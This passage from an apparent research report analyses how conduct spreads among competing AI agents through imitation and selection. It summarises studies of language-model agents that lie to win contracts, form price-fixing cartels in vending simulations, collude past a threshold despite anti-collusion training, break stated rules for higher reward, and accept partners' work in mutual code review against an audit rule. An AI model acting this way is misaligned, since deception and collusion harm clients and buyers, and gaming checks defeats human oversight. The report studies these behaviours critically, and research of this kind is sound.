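The change lowers A's profit by 225 and B's by 450. A now earns more than B, so B copies it. The price then falls to the cost of production, and neither firm makes a profit.

The firms also have trouble returning to lower output. If one of them goes back to 30 units, it earns 450 instead of nothing, but its rival earns 675, so the firm that cut its output has reason to copy the larger output again. Both firms sell at the same price and have the same costs, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, and copying the more profitable firm means copying the larger output. Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms that copy the most profitable output and occasionally experiment will, in the long run, spend nearly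 all their time at the point where price equals cost.

The firms together lose 1,800 from this result, but their customers gain more. The difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay rises by 2,250, from 1,800 to 4,050. When AI agents compete this way on price, they may therefore serve the common good better than if they had all kept their output low.

The outcome also depends on whom the firms compare themselves with. Suppose there are a thousand such markets and a firm can look at firms in all of them. Nearly all the firms that make 30 units earn 900, and the one that makes 45 earns 675, so no firm has a reason to copy it. Harming a rival helps an agent's standing only when the rival is among the peers that copiers look at, as with translators that compete for the same customers and appear on the same small leaderboard. If one translator spends $10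 a day renting computers it doesn't need, and this raises a rival's daily computing bill by $15, it loses $10 but gains $5 relative to that rival.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves a related result for cooperation. Suppose four agents can each put $1 into a pool, which grows sixfold before they split it equally. Each dollar brings its contributor $1.50, so contributing pays no matter what the others do. If three agents contribute, everyone receives $4.50, but the fourth kept its dollar and ends up with $5.50. It would have had $6 if it had contributed. The other three copy it because they see only that it has more than they do.

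The theorem covers populations in which every agent that withholds always earns more than every agent that contributes. If agents revise their behaviour by looking only at each other's payoffs, and random changes favour neither option, then on average no more than half of them contribute in the long run. Random changes alone would lead half to contribute, so copying never helps cooperation in these populations. The paper's calculations of the long-run outcome for 28,000 combinations of settings under the Fermi rule found no exception. When agents instead considered what they themselves would earn by switching, more than half contributed in 90 percent of the settings where contributing was beneficial.

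The ceiling applies to agents that copy the top earner without working out why it earns more. A capable language model that can read the rules of the pool can work this out, so it does not need to copy in this way. It is less clear what such a model would do in a market where it can see its peers' earnings but not how its own actions affect those earnings.

### 512 users with selfish or collective assistants

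In most social dilemmas, contributing leaves the contributor worse off. Willis and colleagues simulated such dilemmas with 512 users who copied the AI set-ups of users with higher payoffs. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The researchers told the model to be, for example, altruistic or prosocial for the Collective attitude, and opportunistic or self-interested for the Selfish one. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

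The assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. They couldn't communicate, and they saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool. The pool doubles, and all players share it equally.
- In the collective risk game, a player keeps one unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group pays, everyone gets two units.
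- In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock such as a forest, either with restraint or intensively. The stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but one round in which everyone harvests a full stock intensively destroys it for good.

Users played at least four games in randomly formed groups before each round of copying by the Fermi rule. Each of the 100 runs had 2,000 of these cycles. The table gives averages over the last 100 cycles, with welfare scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100 percent (the highest).

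| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23 percent, slightly below the 24 percent that would result if nobody ever contributed. Welfare without contributions is above zero because the lowest possible total comes from a group that falls one contribution short, whose members contribute and still suffer the disaster. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish attitude was the most common set-up in the public goods and collective risk games, with 65 and 80 percent of users. In the common-pool game, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Selfish attitude led with 38 percent.

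Group size matters partly because of the payoffs in the public goods game. The game doubles each unit contributed to the pool and splits the result equally among the group. In a group of four, the contributor gets half a unit back, so it loses half a unit. In a group of 64, it gets back only a thirty-second of a unit and loses almost the whole unit. The group's total gain from the contribution is the same in both cases.

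Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, who do very well together and attract copiers. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user has a one in eight chance of landing in such a group of four, and almost no chance in a group of 64. But one of their checks counts against this as the main explanation. Chance groupings should matter less when each user plays more games before anyone copies, yet the Collective shares in small groups hardly changed (40, 19 and 54 percent) when the researchers raised the number of games from four to 16.

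How the strategies respond to each other probably matters more. In a four-player public goods game, the typical Collective strategies of Claude and GPT resemble a rule of contributing if at least one of the other three players did so in the last round, so one contributor can keep others contributing. In a group of 64, a single contributor is only one of the 63 other players that each player sees, so its effect on them is tiny.

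Some of the success in small groups also had little to do with attitude. In the common-pool game, 43 percent of users ended up with Gemini and a Collective attitude, and 41 percent with Gemini and a Selfish one. Users had mostly copied a model that managed the stock well in small groups whichever attitude they gave it. The effect of each attitude also varied by model and game. Across the situations tested, Selfish strategies cooperated 8 to 28 percent of the time and Collective ones 33 to 91 percent.

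The transfer share for attitudes is 1 by design, so the results show only which attitudes win if copying passes them on. The Selfish attitude is only an instruction for an assistant to put its own user first in a particular game, so it is not a resource-acquiring disposition in the full sense.

Stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further, and large groups remained worse off than small ones at every strength tested. The model leaves out reasons other than payoff that people might keep an assistant, such as brand loyalty or the trouble of switching. It also leaves out reputations, contracts and conversation, which can all affect what strategies earn most.

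### When copying the rich spreads generosity

In an early experiment with language models, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, again without contracts or conversation. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so nobody could return a favour directly. But a donor saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

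After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores and wrote modified versions for themselves. The researchers continued this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models that are now long out of date. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, it declined in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

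Selection by wealth can favour generous agents in this game because donors can refuse to give to stingy ones. In the most successful Claude run, strategies grew into detailed formulas that tied each donation to the partner's record. The more generous agents tended to survive in six of that run's generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Initial generosity also mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away at least 50 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed.

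Selection may not have caused all of the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These differences belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version with randomly chosen survivors, so it is unclear how much of the change came from copying rich agents and how much from the models' habits when they rewrite a strategy.

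Giving agents a way to punish didn't always help. In a second version, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of their partner's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up richer than they did without it. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

### Rules that change which strategies win

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such institutions. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Under some conditions they played only once. Under others they played repeatedly with the same partner, could hand their decision to a mediator, or could agree on contracts with payments that depended on what each of them did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted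 on them.

The researchers then used the replicator equation to calculate what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. In this table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff with an even mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
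| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without an institution, selection removed what little cooperation there was. With one, the same kind of selection made cooperation almost universal.

Repeated play shows how this can happen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. After every round there is an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose that some agents always defect, while others start by cooperating and then repeat their partner's last move. Their expected earnings per game are:

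| Agent | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 10 | 4 |
| Defector | 7 | 5 |

When a defector meets a reciprocator, the defector earns 7 and the reciprocator earns 4, so an agent that compares itself only with its current partner will copy defection. But two reciprocators who meet earn 10 each. Once more than a quarter of agents reciprocate, reciprocators earn more on average than defectors, and an agent that compares itself with the whole population will copy them. The choice of comparison group also decided whether firms copied the larger output in the market example. The need for a minimum share of reciprocators may help explain why Vallinder and Hughes saw cooperation grow only in the runs that started out more generous.

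Some institutions worked better than others. When models changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record, payoffs with an even mix reached only 32 percent, or 23 percent when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The researchers could not use this method to calculate the effect of selection. They also proved that all the institutions can support full cooperation among self-interested players, but a population in which everyone always defects can also persist under any of them.

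Cooperative behaviour spread in these calculations even though every model was instructed to maximise its own score, and the most common reason the models gave for cooperating was self-interest. An agent that copied both a model's behaviour and its goal would cooperate while the contract lasted but might stop once it ended. Institutions can therefore make copying safer without improving the copied goals. They can also enable cooperation that harms others. In the market example, a contract would make it easier for two firms to keep their output low at buyers' expense.

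Agents can also agree on a rule by voting. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fishing simulation in which language-model agents could see how successful peers behaved, punish others at a loss to themselves, and vote on a shared catch limit. The agents chose what to learn from their peers, without being told how their catch affected the stock. The researchers then removed parts of this system and measured how many rounds, up to 50, the group lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

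Groups without peer learning or voting lasted 16 rounds on average. Peer learning alone raised this to just 18, while voting alone raised it to 27. When agents started with selfish beliefs, groups with voting alone lasted 38 rounds, and voting alone sometimes did better than voting and peer learning together. This is probably because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses, so its peers copy it before then. Peer learning did better in some groups that started with altruistic beliefs. Voting alone did little for groups running GPT-4o, which lasted 17 rounds on average, compared with 32 for the other two models tested.

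### Copying members of successful groups

Agents can also consider a group's success when choosing whom to copy. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyses public goods games in which each agent belongs to several groups at once. Under one rule, an agent picks one of its groups at random and tends to copy the members who earn most. Under another, it tends to choose the group with the highest average payoff and then copies a random member. A third rule uses both individual and group payoffs.

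Free-riders get higher payoffs than contributors in their own group, so copying the members with the highest payoffs favours free-riding. But the groups with the highest average payoffs usually contain many contributors, so an agent that copies a random member of such a group will probably copy a contributor.

Wang and colleagues derive approximate formulas for how productive the pool must be before copying favours contributors. For a large population in which every agent belongs to two groups of four, the results are:

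| Whom agents copy | Contributing spreads if the pool multiplies contributions by more than |
|---|---|
| Members of successful groups | 1.6 |
| Successful members of successful groups | 3.1 |
| Successful individuals | 4 |

A contributor in a group of four gets its money back only if the pool multiplies contributions by at least four. Copying successful individuals therefore spreads contributing only where it already benefits the contributor, while copying successful groups spreads it under much less favourable conditions. The researchers found this difference in all 24 real networks they examined, including networks of co-authors and email contacts.

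The formula for copying individuals also fits the cooperation ceiling. The required multiplier is g(N − 1)/(N − g), where g is the group size and N is the population size. In a very large population, this is close to g. As the group grows towards the size of the whole population, it rises without limit, and when everyone is in the same group, no multiplier is high enough. Copying successful groups doesn't help in that case either, because there is no other group to compare with, so agents copy at random.

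A marketplace could apply this by ranking teams of agents rather than individuals. It may have to choose this ranking itself, since language models do not seem to prefer copying by group success. When Wang and colleagues asked models from six families which of the three rules they would follow, the models slightly favoured the rule that uses both individual and group success, and ranked group success alone last. However, the models were only answering a question, and their choices had no consequences for them.

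### Bidders that learn to mislead

All the games so far have fixed rules and accurate scoring. In many markets, an agent can also raise its payoff by misleading the people who pay it. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up competitions in which two language-model agents bid for a contract. Each had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines. A third model, GPT-4o, acted as the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. GPT-4o also served as an auditor with access to the private profiles and counted false claims.

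After a bidding session, an agent reviewed its own moves and its opponent's, then rewrote its instructions. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios. When the researchers neither allowed nor forbade deception, win rates rose from 2–10 percent before the revision to 20–48 percent after it. The share of turns with a false claim rose for every model, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5 and from 36 to 48 percent for Grok-4.

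Even before any revision, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions, so revision intensified a habit they already had. Their starting win rates were far below the 50 percent that two evenly matched bidders would average, so the results may apply mainly to bidders with weak offers, who have the most to gain from lying.

It is not clear how much the extra lies contributed to the extra wins. Before revision, explicit permission to deceive made agents lie in more of their turns but did not consistently help them win. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could also do very well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty can win but takes more effort. However, these Gemini agents lied in a smaller share of their turns than after unguided revision but made more distinct false claims per session, with the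 auditor counting more than five compared with just under four. Their success therefore isn't good evidence about honest bidding.

Deceptive strategies carried over better to new jobs than honest ones. Gemini and Qwen3-Max agents that had learned to deceive in one scenario won every contract in nine scenarios they hadn't seen, while a Qwen agent steered towards honesty won 67 percent. This matters because agents gain little by copying a trick that works only in its original setting, whereas a false promise of quick delivery can help sell almost anything.

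The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. The experiment did not test this, because each agent revised its own instructions only once and agents did not copy one another. Showing stability would require introducing a few honest agents into a population of deceivers, preferably with clients who remember who lied to them. The client in this experiment never saw the finished work. A refund for broken promises would affect deception the way fines affected careless answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market.

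### Did the top earners in business simulations behave worse?

Vending-Bench is closer to a real business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. Andon Labs, the testing company that created the benchmark, also runs an Arena version in which several models compete at the same location.

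Some results fit the worry that copying successful agents would spread bad conduct. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 when it ran a machine alone, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, Claude formed a cartel to fix prices.

In other reported results, the agents that behaved badly did not earn the most. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman has an interest in that comparison, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. A summary by the news tracker Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs but had poor earnings.

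A simulated vending contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which behaviour would spread if other agents copied the winner. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, and if buyers always chose the cheapest machine, it would win all of its rivals' customers. But Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent that copied the richest competitor would therefore have copied Opus 5, which took part in the price coordination, rather than Sol, which proposed the deal and broke it.

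These contests can't show whether bad conduct raises earnings, because the models differ in ability as well as conduct. A stronger model may earn more despite lying to suppliers. A fairer test would run the same model under several prompts that differ only in what they permit, and compare the final balances. If the agents allowed to lie earned more, the next step would be to let agents see one another's balances and prompts and choose what to copy.

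## Rule-breaking that pays only when enough agents join

A translation agent that raises its prices alone loses customers to cheaper rivals. If most translators raise their prices together, customers have few alternatives and the translators all earn more. Price-fixing is profitable only when it is common, unlike defection in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives an agent a higher payoff than cooperation however many others defect.

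A practice's tipping point is the share of participants at which it switches from losing to gaining. Below that share, agents that copy high earners abandon the practice, and above it they adopt it. *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (2007) describes such a point in the replicator equation. The point is unstable, so a population exactly at it stays there only until a slight change moves it towards no adopters or all adopters. The reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had a tipping point at one quarter of the population.

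Some agents may still not join after a population passes the tipping point. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses groups that succeed only if enough members contribute at some loss to themselves. If success requires every member, there is a single tipping point, as in the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. If fewer members are enough and the loss is small, a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders can exist above the tipping point. If the loss is too large, there is no tipping point and contributing dies out, whatever share of the population contributes at first.

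### Eight agents and a threshold

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had eight agents play a game in which collusion worked only if at least 2, 4, 6 or 8 of them took part, depending on the threshold set. All the agents ran the small open model Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, they chose at the same time whether to collude, then saw what the others had chosen and how the round had turned out.

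The researchers also trained two versions of the model not to collude, one with DPO and one with GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while GRPO scores several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. With a threshold of 4, the model colluded in 76.8 percent of first-round choices without this training, 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO.

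Collusion rates then climbed again when the threshold was 2 or 4. At thresholds of 6 and 8, early failures drove them down, often to nearly zero by the third round. After a successful first round, agents usually colluded more than 75 percent of the time in the second, and at a threshold of 4 the GRPO version did so every time. In one of its runs, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

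These results probably come from very few groups. The three first-round rates are exactly what 43, 32 and 20 colluders out of 56 would give, and the researchers wrote seven versions of the game for eight players each, which makes 56 players. If each version ran once, at most five GRPO groups can have succeeded in the first round, because each success needs at least four colluders and there were only 20.

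Whether the agents broke a rule is also debatable. In the sample prompt, they choose between investing $1 million in a shared pool and keeping it. The prompt forbids neither, and a successful investment makes everybody richer. Investing was wrong only according to their training. The experiment therefore shows agents giving up a trained preference, which is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than defying an instruction in the prompt would be.

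In a second multi-agent test, Han and colleagues had agents bargain over a city's night-time noise limit, some representing bar owners and others representing residents. Each agent proposed a limit and scored the other proposals, and higher scores gave a proposal more weight. Agents earned more when the final limit was close to their proposal and when they had proposed a big change. They could see one another's proposals and rewards, so they could copy whoever earned most, but this game has no threshold number of participants at which a tactic starts to raise rewards.

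### Where the tipping point lies

The collusion game's sample payoffs are enough to calculate a tipping point, though Han and colleagues do not calculate one. Success multiplies an agent's capital by 1.2. A failed round multiplies colluders' capital by 0.8, while abstainers keep what they have.

Suppose that only colluders benefit from success. Colluding then risks 20 percent to gain 20 percent, so it pays on average when success is more likely than not. With a threshold of 4, a colluder needs at least three of the other seven agents to join. If each of them colludes independently with probability q, the chance of success is

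S = Σ C(7, k) q^k (1 − q)^(7−k), summed over k = 3 to 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of seven. S passes one half when q is about 36 percent.

In the sample prompt, however, success raises everyone's capital, including that of abstainers. Joining then gains 20 percent only if exactly three others collude. It loses 20 percent if fewer than three do, and makes no difference if four or more do. Joining therefore pays on average when exactly three colluders are more likely than fewer than three, which requires q to be above about 46 percent. The same calculation gives these tipping points for the other thresholds:

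| Colluders needed, out of 8 | If only colluders gain | If everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 4 | 36% | 46% |
| 6 | 64% | 72% |
| 8 | 91% | 91% |

The results broadly fit these figures. The untrained model started far above the tipping point for a threshold of 4, and collusion grew. At a threshold of 8, each agent would have to be almost certain that every other agent would collude. Larger rewards lower the tipping point. If success multiplies everyone's capital by 1.8, the tipping point for a threshold of 6 falls from 72 to about 52 percent. In the experiment, the untrained model's collusion tended to rise at that threshold only with this reward.

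The GRPO version is harder to explain because collusion increased even though it started at 35.7 percent. Random variation between small groups could explain this. If every agent colludes with that probability, about 31 percent of groups will have four or more colluders in the first round. If all the agents in those groups then collude, the overall rate rises as long as more than about 7 percent of agents in the groups that fell short also collude, even if collusion declines in most groups.

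A few agents that always collude can also change the outcome. With a threshold of 4 and the sample prompt's payoffs, suppose two of an agent's seven peers always collude. The agent then needs only one more peer to join, and joining is worthwhile once each of the other five colludes with a probability above 17 percent, instead of 46 percent.

In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied such committed minorities among language-model agents that try to choose the same word as a partner. Theoretical estimates of the minority needed to change a population's word range from 10 to 40 percent, and experiments with people found 25 percent. The researchers calculated that in a large population of agents running a DeepSeek model, 3 percent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change would take more than 63 percent. Agreeing on either word earned the same payoff,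 so payoffs alone did not determine how easily the population switched. A smaller minority could sometimes succeed by moving the population to a third word first, but fewer than 10 percent of such detours reduced the total commitment needed.

Agents' initial tendencies can matter as much as the threshold. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran a stag hunt with ten agents using the small model qwen2.5:7b. Each agent could hunt hare for a certain payoff of 12, or hunt stag for a payoff of 20 if all ten did so and nothing otherwise. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other nine agents chooses it with at least 94 percent probability. The agents still settled on stag almost regardless of what they could see of one another, whereas Han and colleagues' agents gave up when success required all eight.

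### Copying a success or expecting others to join

Han and colleagues describe the spread of collusion as imitation, in which agents collude because colluding succeeded last time. Agents could also collude through strategic anticipation, which means predicting what others will do next and choosing the best response, in this case colluding when they expect enough others to join. Under either explanation, agents will usually collude after a successful round and abstain after a failed one. Agents in this game saw everyone's actions as well as the results, so its design cannot separate the two explanations.

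In the sample payoffs, colluders and abstainers both gain 20 percent in a successful round, and colluders do worse than abstainers in a failed one. A colluder never earns more than an abstainer in the same round, so an agent that copied the richest peer in its group would have no reason to start colluding.

An agent's own rewards could have the same effect without any peers to copy. Han and colleagues also tested single agents in situations where breaking a stated rule paid more. A taxi driver, for example, earned $13 by taking a forbidden faster route and $12 by obeying. The GRPO version of Qwen3-8B, which saw only its own past choices and earnings, broke such rules in 23 percent of cases in the first round and 47 percent by the sixth.

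The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence that they anticipated others joining. After five of the eight had joined in the first round, one agent noted the number and added, "maybe others are thinking the same." But this is a selected example, and the reasoning a model writes before deciding does not always determine its decision. In the same run, the last agent joined after the other seven had. It had nothing to gain from joining under the sample payoffs, so it may have just followed the majority.

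Agents follow their peers even without seeing payoffs. In six games, Ilami and Heydari let agents observe one another's past actions but not their earnings. In every game, peers' observed actions helped predict how an agent changed its own behaviour. Agents moved towards what their peers did in five games and away from it in the sixth, where crowding lowered everyone's payoff. That exception suggests that agents took some account of the game rather than just copying common behaviour.

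Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, come closer to showing anticipation. Their agents played a stag hunt in small groups and announced their choices in turn, so later agents could see earlier announcements. The researchers compared these choices with a simple rule that uses the share of peers that have announced stag so far to estimate the chance that any other agent will, then applies the formula for S to work out whether joining is worthwhile. The rule matched 83 percent of 2,852 choices by seven models, and versions that also used earlier rounds matched 85 percent.

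No agent had earned anything from the current round yet, so agents that responded to its announcements were not copying a success from that round. But following the majority would often produce the same choices, and the prompt asked agents to help the group coordinate. The match was also only about 62 percent for Llama-3.1-8b, the weakest model in the comparison.

A more direct test would measure what agents expect others to do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 GPT-5-based agents to predict how many would join an activity that became more valuable as more took part. The predictions changed with the history the researchers showed the agents. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told agents what the others contributed on average and recorded their replies, which separates how an agent responds to a belief from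 how it forms one. The Qwen 2.5 models in that study did not seem to revise their beliefs between rounds, so older, smaller models may be less likely to anticipate what others will do.

Groups that just miss the threshold could also help distinguish imitation from anticipation. If three agents collude when four are needed, an imitator sees that colluding lost money and avoids it. An agent that anticipates what others will do may notice that one more colluder would have been enough, and join if it expects the three to try again. Han and colleagues have published their data, so others could look for such cases.

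Whether agents copy success or anticipate it affects which safeguards would work. Hiding earnings would hinder agents that copy success, but agents that anticipate it might not need to see any attempt succeed. They could still collude if they had another reason to expect others to join, such as a message from a peer.

### When the reward stops or a partner changes

If agents collude because they expect to gain, they should stop when the gains end. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests this with pairs of agents that check each other's work. Each agent tests a piece of code, exchanges two short messages with its partner, and accepts or rejects the partner's result. A rule lets an agent accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters and a message holds only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must reject.

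An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly and another 10 if the partner judges the agent's work correctly. Most of the work is sound, so accepting the partner's work usually earns the first 10 points, whatever the partner does. The game therefore has no tipping point, and it is better evidence about whether collusion lasts than about how it takes hold.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. Once this had happened twice, the pair's history was saved and continued under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

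| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

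Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start collusion, but the agents' memories kept it going. A test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the memory of being rewarded mattered most. When these agents could remember only their last five episodes, collusion ended by the fourth episode after the reward stopped, so having recently colluded without a reward was not enough to sustain it.

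Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. With the reward off, the remaining colluder still accepted in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. The newcomer never accepted, so the habit did not spread through conversation alone.

With the reward on, both agents in a pair accepted together two more times within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs with newcomers from a different model.

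Most of that speed arose because a pair with one colluder needs only the other agent to start accepting, whereas a new pair needs both. Newcomers copying their partners contributed less. Gemini was the only model in which newcomers accepted clearly more often beside a colluder (49 percent) than in new pairs (22 percent). In the other two models, newcomers seem to have learned mainly from the reward, as the first colluders had.

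These rates may overstate how long collusion lasts, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. How long collusion lasts also depends on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended cut collusion to one episode in 25.

As soon as complete logs could fit through the channel, making the rule possible to follow, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents told the truth all 60 times an auditor asked whether their partner had sent its full log, even though their partner lost points as a result. The agents had learned to ignore one unworkable rule and showed no sign of having adopted a general goal of cheating.

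## How much faster copying makes selection

A successful disposition, such as hoarding computing power, can spread through replication or copying. In replication, agents with the disposition launch more new instances of themselves than other agents do, and each new instance needs hardware to run on. In copying, agents that are already running adopt the disposition from a peer, even one from an unrelated lineage, and keep running on the same hardware.

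Suppose one translator in a hundred runs the $80 prompt, which tells the agent to rent computing power, and the other 99 run the $40 prompt. If those 99 stay in business and never change their prompts, the $80 prompt reaches a 99 percent share only when 9,801 agents run it, which takes the marketplace 99 times as much hardware as it had at the start. If the other translators can copy the $80 prompt, it can reach the same share on the original hundred machines.

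### Adding the two rates

Let x be the share of agents with the disposition, and let s be their replication advantage, meaning how much faster their number grows each day than the number of other agents. By the replicator equation, replication alone raises x at the rate s × x(1 − x). Copying adds c × x(1 − x), where the net copying rate c is the chance of switching to the disposition minus the chance of switching away from it, times the number of comparisons each agent makes a day. If copiers always take the whole prompt, the share grows at the combined rate

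x(1 − x)(s + c).

This formula and the times that follow from it are this report's own calculations. The formula assumes a large, well-mixed population in which s and c stay constant. The logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), then rises by s + c every day. As x goes from 1 to 99 percent, it rises by 2 × ln 99, or 9.19, so the takeover lasts 9.19/(s + c) days.

If it costs $800 to set up another translator, and every translator spends all its earnings on new copies, the $80 agents multiply by 10 percent a day and the $40 agents by 5 percent. That makes s 0.05, and replication alone needs 184 days. Now let every agent also compare itself with one random peer a day under the Fermi rule, with β = 1 and a payoff gap of 0.4. This adds c = 0.197 and cuts the time to 37 days. Other combinations give these times:

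| Cost of a new copy | s per day | Comparisons per agent | Days from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0.05 | None | 184 |
| $800 | 0.05 | One a week | 118 |
| $800 | 0.05 | One a day | 37 |
| $800 | 0.05 | One an hour | 2 |
| $40 | 1 | None | 9 |
| $40 | 1 | One a day | 8 |

Copying speeds up the takeover by a factor of 1 + c/s. With daily comparisons, this factor is about five when a new copy costs $800, but only 1.2 when it costs $40. Whether copying makes much difference therefore depends largely on the cost of hardware.

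Frequent copying does not guarantee a high c either. Agents that copy random peers ten times a day, regardless of what those peers earn, have a c of zero. Models like those in the payoff-map experiment could therefore fall far below the rates in the table.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* makes a related comparison for a population whose environment has just changed. The best strategy used to be choosing a certain action 40 percent of the time, and is now choosing it 60 percent of the time. One agent in 10,000 already does so. If the others never change, the population adapts only because the well-adapted lineage multiplies faster, and it takes about 145 generations to cut the loss in growth to 1 percent of its initial size. This falls to 22 generations if the others also close a tenth of the gap each generation and pass on what they have learned, and to 6.2 if they try one random improvement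 per generation before learning.

Most of the 145 generations go by while the well-adapted lineage is still rare. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that the average time a rare type needs to catch up with a common one is at least the natural logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage. A type that starts out a thousand times rarer and grows 5 percent a day faster needs at least 138 days on average.

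Learners in the first of these models avoid the delay because they move straight towards the best behaviour, whether or not anyone already has it. Agents that only copy can't do this, since they need a peer who already has the behaviour. The drop from 145 generations to 22 comes from inherited learning, so it probably overstates how much copying alone would speed up selection.

### How farming spread

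Farming could spread because farmers had more children or because hunter-gatherers took it up, and archaeologists have estimated how much each route contributed. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, used dates from about 900 sites to calculate how fast farming moved across Europe, then compared these speeds with those expected from each route. Adoption by hunter-gatherers best matched the speeds in Northern Europe, the Alpine region and west of the Black Sea. In the Balkans and Central Europe, the reproduction and movement of farmers also played a part.

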